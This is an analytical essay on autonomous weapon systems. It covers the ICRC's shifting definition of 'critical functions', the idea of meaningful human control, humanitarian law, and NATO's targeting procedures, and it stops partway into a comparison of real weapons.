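# Meaningful human control and the undefined "critical functions" of weapon systems

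## What is an autonomous weapon, and which of its functions are called critical?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980 and searches for incoming missiles and aircraft and fires on them by itself. States have debated for more than a decade whether such weapons need their own rules, and much of the debate is about which parts of a weapon's operation people must control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote and strengthen the law of armed conflict, introduced the term "critical functions" for those parts in 2014. It means selecting and attacking targets, as distinct from other functions a weapon may perform on its own, such as flight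 and navigation.

Most definitions of AWS share this core. The US Department of Defense, for instance, defines an AWS as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where engaging a target means applying force to it. However, Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that there is no authoritative or generally accepted account of what selecting a target consists of, although nearly every definition depends on the word.

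### From activation to strike

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, describes how an autonomous attack happens. After a person activates or launches the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. Software compares the readings with a target profile, a stored and generalised description of the kind of thing the weapon should strike, such as the radar signature or the shape of a type of military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon applies force without anyone approving the individual strike.

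Roboticists call this kind of arrangement a closed loop of "sense-think-act", and the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) applies the phrase to weapons. The "think" step may be a very simple comparison. An anti-personnel landmine, for example, goes through the whole sequence with almost no machinery. A soldier activates the mine by laying and arming it. Its trigger then responds to pressure, and a match with its target profile sets off the explosive. That profile amounts to "anything above a certain weight", so a soldier, a farmer or a child can match it.

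The mine also shows the difference between two kinds of predictability. A weapon is predictable in the narrow sense if its user knows the process by which it works, and in the broad sense if the user knows what will happen when they activate it. A landmine can work every time, by a process its user understands completely, and still be unpredictable in the broad sense, because the user does not know who will step on it or when. The 2019 ICRC report makes the same point about anti-radar loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, which wait over an area until they detect a radar. The user may know exactly which type of radar signal will trigger a strike, but not which radar the weapon will hit, where that radar will be, when the strike will happen, or whether civilians will be nearby.

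The person who activates an autonomous weapon system sets the conditions for a strike but does not decide exactly what it will hit, where or when. By contrast, someone who launches an ordinary guided missile at a chosen bridge may wait an hour for the impact, but has already decided on the target, the place and the approximate time.

How much remains open depends on how the weapon is used as well as on its design. A person who activates a weapon for ten minutes over open sea, against fast objects flying towards a ship, leaves it few possible targets. The same sensors and software could produce very different results over a town. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, limits on the task, the area, the length of operation and the environment can make the consequences more predictable, but some uncertainty always remains because the surroundings trigger the attack. The armed forces that use AWS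 today mostly observe such limits, typically aiming the weapons at missiles, radars and warships in places where few or no civilians are present.

### Why the debate is about functions

A weapon can do a great deal by itself without being an AWS. An armed drone may fly and navigate automatically while a distant operator decides what to strike. A missile may lock on to a target a person has chosen and follow it through evasive turns. The ICRC does not count either as an AWS on that basis alone, because a person has determined the specific target. By contrast, a weapon fixed to the ground may still be highly autonomous in the respect that concerns the ICRC.

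Artificial intelligence is not a reliable marker of an AWS either. Most existing AWS run on simple, rule-based software, and a mine needs no software. Machine learning matters to the debate because it can make the process inside the weapon hard to understand, which adds unpredictability in the narrow sense to the broad unpredictability that every AWS has. There is also no technical boundary between "automated" and "autonomous". Engineers use the two words inconsistently, and systems they once called autonomous are now often called automated. The ICRC's 2019 report treats automated and autonomous systems as one category.

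For these reasons the ICRC considers that a manufacturer could add autonomy in targeting to almost any weapon, in some cases through a software update. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 met the ICRC's definition of an AWS, while another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the decision to attack to a human operator. The numbers are old, but the differences among these systems are why a list of machines would be a poor basis for a rule. Some weapons can operate in either way, so whether an air defence battery operates as an AWS can depend on how its crew has set it.

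The boundary can also move during a mission. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a paper of February 2026, discusses "last mile targeting", AI's possible role in the final approach of a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost contact with its operator. The ICRC's approach would classify such a drone by whether it continues towards the vehicle its pilot chose or finds a new one itself.

### The two critical functions

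The ICRC's 2019 report says that selecting a target covers searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting it, and that attacking a target covers using force against it, whether to neutralise, damage or destroy it. The first list includes tracking, even though a missile that tracks a pre-chosen target is not an AWS. This is consistent if tracking counts only when it is part of how the weapon selects its own target. The ICRC has since changed its wording but has kept selection and attack as the two basic functions.

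A machine can perform one function, selecting or attacking a target, and leave the other to a person. In 2019 the ICRC described "sentry" weapons, which some countries had placed at borders or mounted on vehicles, that identified and selected human targets by themselves but could fire only after a person had checked the target and authorised the attack. These weapons fell outside the ICRC's definition, which requires the machine to perform both functions. Manufacturers had also offered versions, however, that could attack without authorisation.

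"Select" is the much harder of the two words. In everyday speech it means to choose among alternatives, and in an autonomous attack the choice has two parts. A person chooses a category, such as enemy rocket launchers of a certain type within a certain area, and the machine finds the particular launcher it will strike. If selection includes both parts, then people and machines share it, and no weapon selects its targets entirely without human intervention. If it includes only the finding, then an AWS does select by itself, but the word obscures how much the people who wrote the target profile contributed. Sari sets out both readings and finds that neither is generally accepted. The machine's part is not trivial on either reading. Sari notes in a shorter article, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), that deciding mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets does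 not settle whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common way to describe the human role is to place the person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, where the loop is the cycle that runs from sensing to striking. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces how people use the terms and cites a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch for the first of them:

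- With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and apply force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon carries out the process by itself while a person oversees it and can step in.
- With a human out of the loop (some writers prefer "off the loop"), no person takes part in the process after activation.

In practice, a weapon with a human "in the loop" does not attack unless that person acts, whereas a weapon with a human "on the loop" attacks unless that person intervenes.

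A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore still an AWS. The ICRC's position paper counts supervised weapons as AWS and reports that a human operator supervises almost all existing AWS in real time, with mines the obvious exception. According to the 2019 report, supervision is useful only if the operator continuously understands the situation, has enough time to intervene, and has a means of doing so, such as a working communication link. Time is often short, and air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could deactivate them.

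The loop vocabulary is useful, but it gives uncertain results even in ordinary cases. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics and AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to launch, but not if it includes only the missile's flight to the target. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, describes a similar difficulty with a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. Its commander can switch it off, which sounds like supervision, but Reitinger classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself once it is on. He concedes that the difference between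 the two categories is one of degree.

### Weapons and decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, or otherwise informs their decisions, but unlike an AWS it does not itself apply force. Sari infers from this difference that an AWS is legally a weapon, so the rules on weapons govern it directly. Sari also infers that an AWS is usually a machine in the field with limited sensors and computing power, whereas a decision-support system may draw on everything a military headquarters can collect and process. Sari therefore expects AWS, for the foreseeable future, to perform only tasks near the end of targeting, such as matching an object to a profile, after people and other systems have done the earlier work.

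The same technology can be used for decision support or in an autonomous weapon system (AWS). If image-recognition software marks a vehicle on a screen and an officer decides whether to fire, the software supports the officer's decision. It becomes part of an AWS if an engineer connects its output to the weapon's trigger, a step the ICRC's 2019 report anticipated.

The talks on AWS and the ICRC's position paper both focus on weapons, and the position paper explicitly excludes decision-support systems. Discussion elsewhere has widened to include these systems. In a 2026 review, SIPRI dates the change to 2023 and attributes much of the recent interest in decision-support systems to reports of how armed forces used AI in Gaza and Ukraine. A person who approves a machine's proposals one after another is formally in the loop, but that alone does not show how much the person decides.

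### The law and the talks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to AWS. Three of its rules come up constantly:

- Distinction: parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
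- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide upon an attack must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

The ICRC insists that people must comply with these rules and cannot pass the obligation to a weapon. However, the user of an AWS, who bears that obligation, does not know the specific target when activating it. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every strike that could follow would be lawful. Sari disputes that anyone can complete that judgement before the weapon has found its target.

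States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover particular types of weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty had 128 states parties in September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that most others support.

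The drafting takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of government delegations that the CCW's members set up. Its subject is "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The group's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, also covers systems whose use destroys objects or injures people without killing anyone. The group uses the word "characterization" where others would say "definition", and its task has been to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding in advance whether that instrument would bind states. It agreed on a set of elements in September 2026, and in November, as Anews reported, a review conference extended its work through 2027 and 2028 with the legal form still undecided. The ICRC submits papers to the group but is not a state party, so it has no vote in the consensus and depends on governments to take up its terms.

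## What has the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for?

In 2014 the ICRC asked states to consider human control over the critical functions of weapons, without proposing a rule. Since 2021 it has asked for a treaty that would ban two types of autonomous weapon systems and limit all the others. The treaty would still let some weapons select and attack targets by themselves, so the later request differs from the earlier one in substance as well as firmness.

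### The changing list of functions

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapon systems (AWS) in 2011. In March 2014 it brought together 13 independent experts and representatives of 21 states in Geneva. For that meeting, the ICRC (2014) defined AWS as weapons with autonomy in the critical functions of "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". Acquiring a target roughly means detecting and locating it.

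At the first CCW meeting on the subject that May, the ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons* (2014), called the potential absence of human control over these four functions "the central issue". It asked states, among other things, whether the required level of control is the same in all circumstances and whether autonomy is necessary at all if an operator could do the same job by remote control, but it did not say how much control it wanted.

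The ICRC changed its list in April 2015. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015) described an AWS as a weapon that can "select (i.e. search for or detect, identify, track)" and attack targets without human intervention. This version dropped "acquiring" and included tracking in selecting, whereas the 2014 list had named the two separately. The ICRC nevertheless presented it as its 2014 proposal. It said it had singled out these functions because they are the most relevant to targeting decisions, and therefore to the legal rules on what a force may attack. It also said it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium".

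The 2015 wording listed searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection, but not choosing a target. A year later the ICRC (2016) added "select" to this list of parts. The word therefore has a wide sense, which covers everything from the search onwards, and a narrow sense within it, which the ICRC did not explain. An undated ICRC set of questions and answers from after the 2014 meeting instead gives the critical functions as "identifying and attacking targets".

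These differences matter mainly when people and machines share the work, because a weapon that does everything from search to strike by itself falls under every version. Suppose software finds and tracks five vehicles, an operator picks one, and the weapon then strikes it. The machine has done everything on the 2015 list, but under the 2016 list a person has done part of the selecting. States later argued over the same verbs in the GGE, where the ICRC made a drafting proposal on "identify" in 2025.

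The 2016 paper also divided the life of a weapon into three stages: development, which includes programming; deployment, which includes the decision to activate; and operation, when the weapon selects and attacks. People clearly exercise control during the first two stages. The ICRC asked whether programming a weapon and deciding to deploy it in a particular context can make up for having little or no control during operation, or whether a person must also judge each attack. It left the question open. Requiring a person to judge each attack would rule out every AWS, because a weapon that waits for that judgement is not an AWS.

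### The ethical argument

In August 2017 the ICRC convened a round table of independent experts on the ethics of AWS. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC drew on that meeting to conclude that people must keep control over weapon systems and the use of force, both to comply with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns. The ethical case rests on human agency, moral responsibility and human dignity. The ICRC (2021) restated it in the background paper to its recommendations, roughly as follows.

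The ICRC argues that people have moral agency and responsibilities that guide what they do, and that machines, however sophisticated, have neither. A decision to kill is morally responsible only if a person has really deliberated about it. When a weapon applies force because sensor readings match a target profile, nobody has deliberated about killing the particular person it strikes, so nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised that person's dignity. The ICRC adds that a human being may hold fire even when the law would permit the shot, and that a machine process removes this possibility of restraint.

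The concern about dignity is partly about how people die. The ICRC reported that one speaker at the 2014 meeting argued that this matters even if they are lawful targets. A participant added that a community might be more aggrieved if a machine had done the killing, especially if nobody could be held to account.

The ICRC connects this argument to the law through the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899 and is repeated in many later treaties. Under the clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. The clause's legal effect is disputed. Some experts at the 2014 meeting thought that states must assess new weapons against it, while others read it only as a reminder that other international law still applies where no treaty does.

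In 2018 the ICRC wrote that the combined ethical concerns were "perhaps precluding" AWS that target people, and might even limit AWS that target objects, depending on the danger to human life. It quoted this passage again in 2021.

### The recommendations of 2021

As late as 2019 the ICRC was still asking for "practical elements of human control over the critical functions". In the years before 2021 it had also proposed general types of limit to states, but had left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. In May 2021 the ICRC settled that point and recommended a set of legally binding rules:

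- a ban on unpredictable AWS, whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- a ban on AWS "designed or used to apply force against persons"
- limits on all other AWS, covering the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

The ICRC also changed its definition of AWS to weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It dropped the bracketed lists of verbs, and its recommendations do not mention critical functions. It offered a simpler test for telling an AWS from other weapons, which is whether a person chooses the specific target. This depends more on what the user has decided than on the steps inside the machine. In the example of the five vehicles, the operator chose the vehicle, so by this test the weapon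 is not an AWS.

The proposed ban on unpredictable systems covers weapons whose users cannot foresee what will trigger a strike. Here the ICRC is most worried about machine learning, particularly if the software can change its own targeting criteria during use. Nobody could then predict what the weapon would attack, or explain afterwards why it had attacked a particular target.

The ICRC gives legal as well as ethical reasons for banning AWS that target people. A person's legal status can change between activation and strike. For example, a soldier may surrender or be wounded, or a civilian may stop taking part in the fighting. The ICRC believes the signs of such a change vary too much to store in a target profile. The edition of its position paper posted in March 2026 gives the example of two soldiers, one laying down a weapon to surrender and the other about to raise a weapon and fire.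 Their movements could look similar to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states regard it as a sign of surrender and others as a request to talk.

The limits on targets also stem from the concern that circumstances may change. Military objectives "by nature" are objects that are military in themselves, such as warships, tanks and military radars. A civilian lorry that carries troops to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way. Someone who activates an AWS against such lorries cannot know whether the one it finds will still be carrying troops. Limits on duration and area leave less time and space for circumstances to change, and keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces the harm if something goes wrong. The ICRC based these limits on how armed forces already use their AWS.

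With these recommendations, the ICRC also effectively answers the question of 2016. It accepts that a person may program and activate a weapon and let the machine select the particular target in attacks on objects, provided that the limits are tight enough for that person to anticipate the results. It does not accept this for attacks on people. The ICRC has thus moved from a general demand for control over the critical functions to a list of conditions under which a machine may perform them.

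### From recommendations to treaty language

In March 2024, the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* suggested how states could write these rules into a treaty. It proposed defining an AWS by its design, as a weapon system that can select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. Under this definition, a weapon that a person only supervises is still an AWS. The submission also proposed disregarding human inputs that "do not materially affect" how the weapon selects or engages its targets, so a manufacturer could not avoid the treaty by adding a button that has no real effect on either.

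Under the draft ban on unpredictable AWS, a weapon would be lawful only if its user could understand, predict and explain how it will function, in particular what will trigger it, and could also predict and limit its effects. Read literally, this would ban a weapon that had hit only tanks in thousands of tests if nobody could explain how it recognised them. The scope of the ban therefore depends on how full an explanation has to be. The current position paper lists AWS that incorporate machine learning among the weapons likely to have unpredictable effects, but the ICRC has not said how much understanding of such software would be sufficient.

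The draft ban on anti-personnel AWS covers any such weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any whose target profile otherwise represents a person. It would apply to a drone that searches for faces and to one that fires at anything warm and upright. Both bans extend to developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring the weapons, and the treaty would bind armed groups in civil wars as well as states.

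No article in the submission requires human control. The ICRC calls control a principle that should guide how states draft and interpret the treaty, "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". It reasons that IHL requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage of its use, and so does not prohibit every AWS. This is a change from 2014, when the ICRC spoke of control over functions. For example, a ship's crew that switches on an automatic gun against incoming missiles does not control which missile the gun selects first, but may still control the effects if missiles are the only objects within range and the crew can switch the gun off.

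One advantage of this approach is that states could agree on the treaty without first defining "meaningful human control". They would instead have to agree on how long, over how large an area and against how many targets an AWS may operate. The ICRC has not proposed figures for any of these limits, and a single figure seems unlikely to suit both a naval gun and a loitering weapon that searches for radars.

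The ICRC's current position keeps both bans and is in some respects stricter than its 2021 position. In 2021 it gave military objectives by nature as an example of how states might limit targets. In 2024 it asked for that limit outright, and it still does. Its wording on civilians has changed twice. In 2021 it suggested, again as an example, confining AWS to places without civilians or civilian objects. In the 2024 draft it asked for limits that would include avoiding concentrations of civilians. It now says the treaty must confine AWS to situations where neither civilians nor civilian objects are present.

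The supervision requirement is weaker because it applies only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where a person cannot supervise and intervene, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. States agreed to a similar rule in 1907 for naval contact mines, which had to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

The current paper still defines AWS by the selection and engagement of targets, but it uses "critical function" only once in its running text, in a passage on how reliably a weapon selects targets. Earlier, in October 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly called on states to conclude negotiations on binding rules by 2026. The CCW talks have not met that deadline.

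### Mines and old air defences

One objection to the ICRC's definition is that it covers landmines and the air defence guns navies have used for decades, while most people are worried about much more advanced weapons. British officials presenting their government's policy at the 2014 meeting reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", a description no existing weapon met. The US policy presented at the same meeting covered weapons already in service but left out mines. Others wanted to separate "highly automated" weapons from autonomous ones and regulate only the autonomous ones.

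The ICRC replied in 2016 that the core legal and ethical questions are the same for both. It also argued that existing weapons are useful evidence because they show which restrictions have made autonomy acceptable in practice. In 2015, it had warned that states could neglect the AWS they already had if they discussed only hypothetical ones.

Since 2021 the ICRC has had a better reply: a weapon can meet the definition without being banned. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles while a sailor watches could meet all the proposed limits. The ICRC treats mines as a precedent. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997 a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC proposes the same distinction between people and objects for AWS.

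This seems to meet the objection for guns at sea, but other cases are harder. A gun that protects a base at the edge of a town may fire only at rockets, yet it is surrounded by civilian objects. A simple anti-vehicle mine, which a bus can set off as easily as a tank, would appear to break the limit on targets, even though the ICRC cites anti-vehicle mines as weapons that IHL still permits. The ICRC states that its proposed rules would add to existing weapons treaties and not displace them, but this does not settle what would happen to a weapon that an existing treaty allows and the new rules would not.

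### Accuracy

Supporters of AWS argue that machines may one day spare civilians better than people do. Two speakers at the 2014 meeting made this case, assuming the technology could eventually comply with IHL without human intervention. They said that a machine feels no fear or hatred, can take extra precautions because it does not need to protect itself, and can record everything it does. Another participant suggested that states may even have a duty to explore technology that might reduce the harm of war. Several others answered that remotely operated weapons could offer many of the same advantages. Remote operation does allow recording and reduce the risk to soldiers, but it is less helpful where the enemy has jammed the operator's link or a missile arrives too fast for anyone to react. These situations are among the main military reasons for wanting autonomy.

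The ICRC argued in 2021 that people who use AWS against targets they have not specifically chosen should be compared with people who use ordinary weapons against targets they have chosen. It rejected a comparison between humans and machines because people use both kinds of weapon. It concluded that AWS make targeting less precise, since their users decide in more general terms and know less about what the weapon will hit, where and when. Armed forces could also put better sensors and guidance into weapons whose targets a person chooses.

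Part of this disagreement is about what "accurate" means. It can mean that a weapon hits the object it aims at, or that it aims at the right object. An AWS might be better than a person at hitting a target but worse at selecting the right one. The ICRC's current paper treats reliability in selecting a target separately from accuracy in striking it.

The ICRC's choice of comparison is sound, but its conclusion that AWS always add to the user's difficulties is stronger than its argument supports. An ordinary missile fired at the place where a rocket launcher stood an hour ago will hit that place whatever is there now. An AWS that searched for the launcher might find nothing and not fire. The ICRC offers no data on how common such cases are. It argues that the duty to take precautions may require a commander to choose another weapon over an AWS if the other weapon would reduce civilian harm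 by letting a person intervene. By the same reasoning, an AWS could be the better choice where it was the least harmful weapon available, although the ICRC does not say so.

### Dignity and other ways of killing

One objection to the argument from dignity is that it would also condemn much lawful warfare. Soldiers have long killed people they never saw, and an artillery crew that shells a barracks does not deliberate about each person inside. If killing someone without deliberating about that individual violates human dignity, AWS are not unusual in doing so. The objection also applies within the ICRC's own proposals, which would ban an autonomous weapon that fires at a single soldier in a field but only restrict one that sinks a warship, though it may kill dozens of sailors.

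The ICRC's test for an AWS suggests a way to distinguish it from artillery. When artillery shells a barracks, somebody chose that target and time and can answer for the choice, whereas nobody chose the particular target of an AWS. On this reading, dignity requires a human decision about the specific attack, but not thought about every victim. This claim is more modest than the slogan "death by algorithm", which the ICRC also uses, but it is easier to defend.

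The warship is a harder case. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that people who oppose letting algorithms decide who lives or dies do not always make clear whether they would rule out all AWS, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. The ICRC itself thinks the ethical concerns apply to every AWS that endangers people and are "most acute" when the weapon targets them. It also quoted a 2020 report in which it and SIPRI noted that military aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people inside could raise such concerns too.

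The line between people and objects is therefore one of degree. The ICRC has practical reasons for drawing it there. States drew similar lines when they prohibited blinding laser weapons and the use of exploding bullets against people. The line also fits current practice, since the ICRC knew in 2021 of no anti-personnel AWS in use apart from landmines. These are good reasons to expect that states could agree on the ban, but they do not explain why a machine process that kills an infantryman offends dignity more than one that kills a sailor.

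In its current position paper, the ICRC leaves ethics outside the scope and defends the proposed ban mainly on legal grounds, above all the difficulty of recognising who is surrendering, wounded or not taking part in the fighting. That difficulty is partly technical. If engineers built a machine that recognised surrender as reliably as a soldier does, the legal argument would be much weaker, and the case for a permanent ban would depend far more on ethical arguments about agency and dignity.

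## What happens between detecting an object and attacking it?

Armed forces seldom select a target in one step. Before a planned air strike, different people decide which kinds of object are worth attacking, find particular ones, check the intelligence, consider the law, rank the targets, and confirm that the aircrew is looking at the right building. Sari points out that a machine could in principle do each of these tasks. An AWS performs some of them and people do the rest, so saying that a weapon "selects its own targets" is vague unless one specifies which tasks it performs.

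NATO's procedures are a convenient guide because they separate the tasks and name most of them.

### Targets planned in advance

NATO uses deliberate targeting against targets that it already knows to exist in the area of operations. Suppose an intelligence analyst suspects that a warehouse holds ammunition. Going by Sari's account of the alliance's 2021 targeting doctrine, the warehouse would pass through roughly these steps before anyone attacked it:

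- Target sets: the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, approves the sets of targets that staff may develop. If ammunition stores are not in an approved set, the matter ends there.
- Development: analysts locate the warehouse, describe it, work out what the enemy uses it for and assess how much it matters. During this time it is on the Candidate Target List, with other objects that nobody has yet validated.
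- Quality control: staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent, and whether its sources are credible.
- Validation: a review considers whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. If it passes, it goes on the Joint Target List, or on the Restricted Target List if special limits apply. There is also a No-Strike List.
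- Prioritization: staff rank the validated targets, consider which weapons would suit them and estimate the harm to civilians. The joint force commander then approves the Joint Prioritized Target List, which is an order to the commands below to attack what is on it.
- Positive identification: the aircrew establish, by sight or with electronic equipment, that the object in front of them is the warehouse on the list.

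Staff also consider other criteria, such as whether an attack would be consistent with the alliance's public messaging. Some sensitive targets need approval from national governments or the strategic command.

Staff at a headquarters validate the target by judging a file about the warehouse, possibly weeks before the strike. By the time of the strike, the enemy may have moved the ammunition, or the crew may be looking at the warehouse next door. The last step, positive identification, matches the file to a real building. NATO expects it to provide "reasonable certainty" that the building is a valid military objective. However, Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof's warning that a force can sometimes meet the formal requirement with a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target.

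### Targets that appear suddenly

NATO uses dynamic targeting for objects that call for an immediate response and that it did not expect, could not locate, or did not choose for attack in time for the deliberate cycle. Staff apply the same kinds of criteria, but more quickly and in less detail. The seven steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

If a surveillance drone films a rocket launcher leaving a wood, staff have found it. They fix it by establishing exactly where it is and collecting more information about it. They then track it so that they do not confuse it with another vehicle when it drives through a village. In the "target" step, staff check the rules of engagement and estimate the harm to civilians, and the person with authority over the attack approves or refuses it. If the attack is approved, the force fires (engage). Afterwards it collects what it can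 learn from the strike (exploit) and judges whether the strike worked (assess). A single team may do all this in quick succession. Soldiers who meet an enemy at close range do not have time to go through these steps and make the whole decision themselves.

The work of an AWS resembles this short sequence much more than the deliberate cycle. For example, people decide in advance that rocket launchers are worth attacking. A weapon that searches for them then has to find, fix and perhaps track one, and a match with its target profile replaces the approval that a person would otherwise give.

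This fits Sari's expectation that AWS will perform only the late tasks of targeting. To carry out the whole deliberate cycle, a weapon would also need constant network access and would have to judge how far to trust its sources. Current software cannot make that judgement reliably. Even at headquarters, where computing power and time are less scarce, armed forces have automated only particular tasks. For instance, Project Maven, a US programme, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images, but people decide what to do about them.

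Sari's expectation depends partly on how little computing power fits into a weapon. A weapon with a good data link could use a headquarters' computers and leave more of the cycle to software, but this would be little help if the enemy jammed the link.

### Five meanings of "identify"

Both of NATO's procedures involve identifying things at several points, and the word does not mean the same each time. Sari finds at least five senses of "identify" in the record of the UN talks:

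- Detection: a sensor picks out an object against its background, without establishing what the object is.
- Recognition of one intended target: the weapon confirms that an object is the particular one that somebody has already chosen.
- Matching to a profile: the weapon scans an area and establishes that an object belongs to a category, such as launchers of a certain type.
- Building the profile: before activation, people define the category and the characteristics by which the weapon will recognise its members.
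- Legal classification: somebody decides that the object is a military objective and that the law permits an attack on it.

The difference between recognising one intended target and matching to a profile is especially important for AWS, even though the sensors and software could be much the same in both cases. When a weapon looks for one particular launcher, a person has chosen the target beforehand, and attacking any other launcher is a mistake. Every launcher of that type in the area is a valid match for a weapon that only has a profile, and nobody has decided which of them to attack. Sari regards profile matching as the dominant sense in the talks today.

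A match is also different from a legal classification. For objects that are military by nature, such as rocket launchers, the classification follows closely from the match. But correctly recognising a lorry gives almost no indication of whether attacking it is lawful.

Sari argues that people necessarily build the profile, because this happens before deployment, and concludes that identification is never fully automated, even in an AWS. That conclusion is clearly true of a stored list of radar signals, and true in a weaker sense of machine learning. Engineers choose the examples, but the software learns which features of the images distinguish a launcher from other vehicles, and the engineers may not know what those features are.

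### Narrow and wide senses of "select"

In its narrow sense, selecting a target means using the information from identification to make a choice, such as whether to attack this object or another one. The law sometimes uses the word this way. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires an attacker selecting among several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage to choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. The rule assumes that the attacker has already identified all the objectives. In a 2019 judgment, the International Criminal Court likewise described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack".

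The wide sense adds everything from the search onwards. Both senses can easily appear in the same discussion. The ICRC's 2016 expert meeting used the wide sense as its basis for discussion, and a speaker there described a gun system called Sentry Tech. Its sensors detect and identify people and alert an operator, who fires the gun remotely from a control station. The speaker said that the decision to select and attack remained with the operator. This is correct in the narrow sense, but in the wide sense the machine had already done a good part of the selecting.

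Sari prefers the wide sense, partly because some of the work does not divide neatly into identifying and selecting. Target development involves both finding things out and deciding which objects to pursue. Quality control involves neither producing new information about the target nor choosing what to do with it. The narrow sense, in which selection means only the final approval, would also let a force claim that a person selects every target merely because someone routinely agrees to whatever the machine proposes.

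People and machines always share selection, in both the wide and the narrow sense. Even the narrow sense covers a series of choices, and people make the early ones when they approve target sets and put objects on lists. Sari concludes that the important question is which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the weapon. This is a better question than whether a weapon "selects", and it can be answered for a particular weapon used in a particular way.

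The narrow sense also makes some AWS seem less impressive than their reputation suggests. A weapon that attacks the first object to match its profile does not compare that object with any other. The only remaining decision is whether to strike, and the weapon's settings determine that. The weapon mainly finds the target, but this determines who or what it destroys, so a definition that counted only choosing between objects would miss much of what worries people about such weapons.

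### Which functions are critical?

When the ICRC named selecting and attacking as the critical functions, it did not work through a weapon's other functions in detail. Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), proposes a test for doing so. A function is critical if autonomy in it creates a substantial likelihood of breaking IHL, which in practice means that the function is part of the interaction between the weapon and its targets. Hayir applies the test to five groups of functions that SIPRI used in its survey of 381 systems:

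- Mobility, such as navigation, take-off and landing, is not critical.
- Health management, such as refuelling and detecting faults, is not critical.
- Targeting is always critical.
- Intelligence, such as detecting objects and assessing threats, is critical if the attack depends on it, so one has to look at each case.
- Interoperability, or working together with other machines or people, is not critical in itself for now. It could become so if groups of machines make decisions that people cannot follow or interrupt.

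Hayir's treatment of intelligence is persuasive. Assessing threats can be most of the work of developing a target, so a machine may heavily influence an attack before what a military manual would call an engagement begins. On this view, examining only the last few seconds before a strike would not be enough.

Hayir is less convincing on mobility, arguing that if a weapon broke the law, the autonomy of its navigation would not be the reason. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting gave an example that suggests otherwise. A ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack, but complete freedom over its route, could harm civilians by driving through a village. One could reply that this is an accident on the way to an attack, and that a lorry with a human driver could cause the same damage, but a commander who has to spare civilians would still want to control the route.

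SIPRI's groups also do not clearly separate the functions. SIPRI puts homing, the ability to follow a specified target, under mobility, but in a missile's last seconds of flight, homing is hard to distinguish from the tracking that the ICRC counted as part of selection. Hayir's test would work better on individual tasks than on these groups.

### Who does what in real weapons

Weapons can be compared by who or what sets the category of target, finds the particular object, and commits to the strike. Committing means taking the last step, after which the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it. In all the cases below, people set the category, at least in broad terms, but the cases differ in who or what performs the other two tasks.

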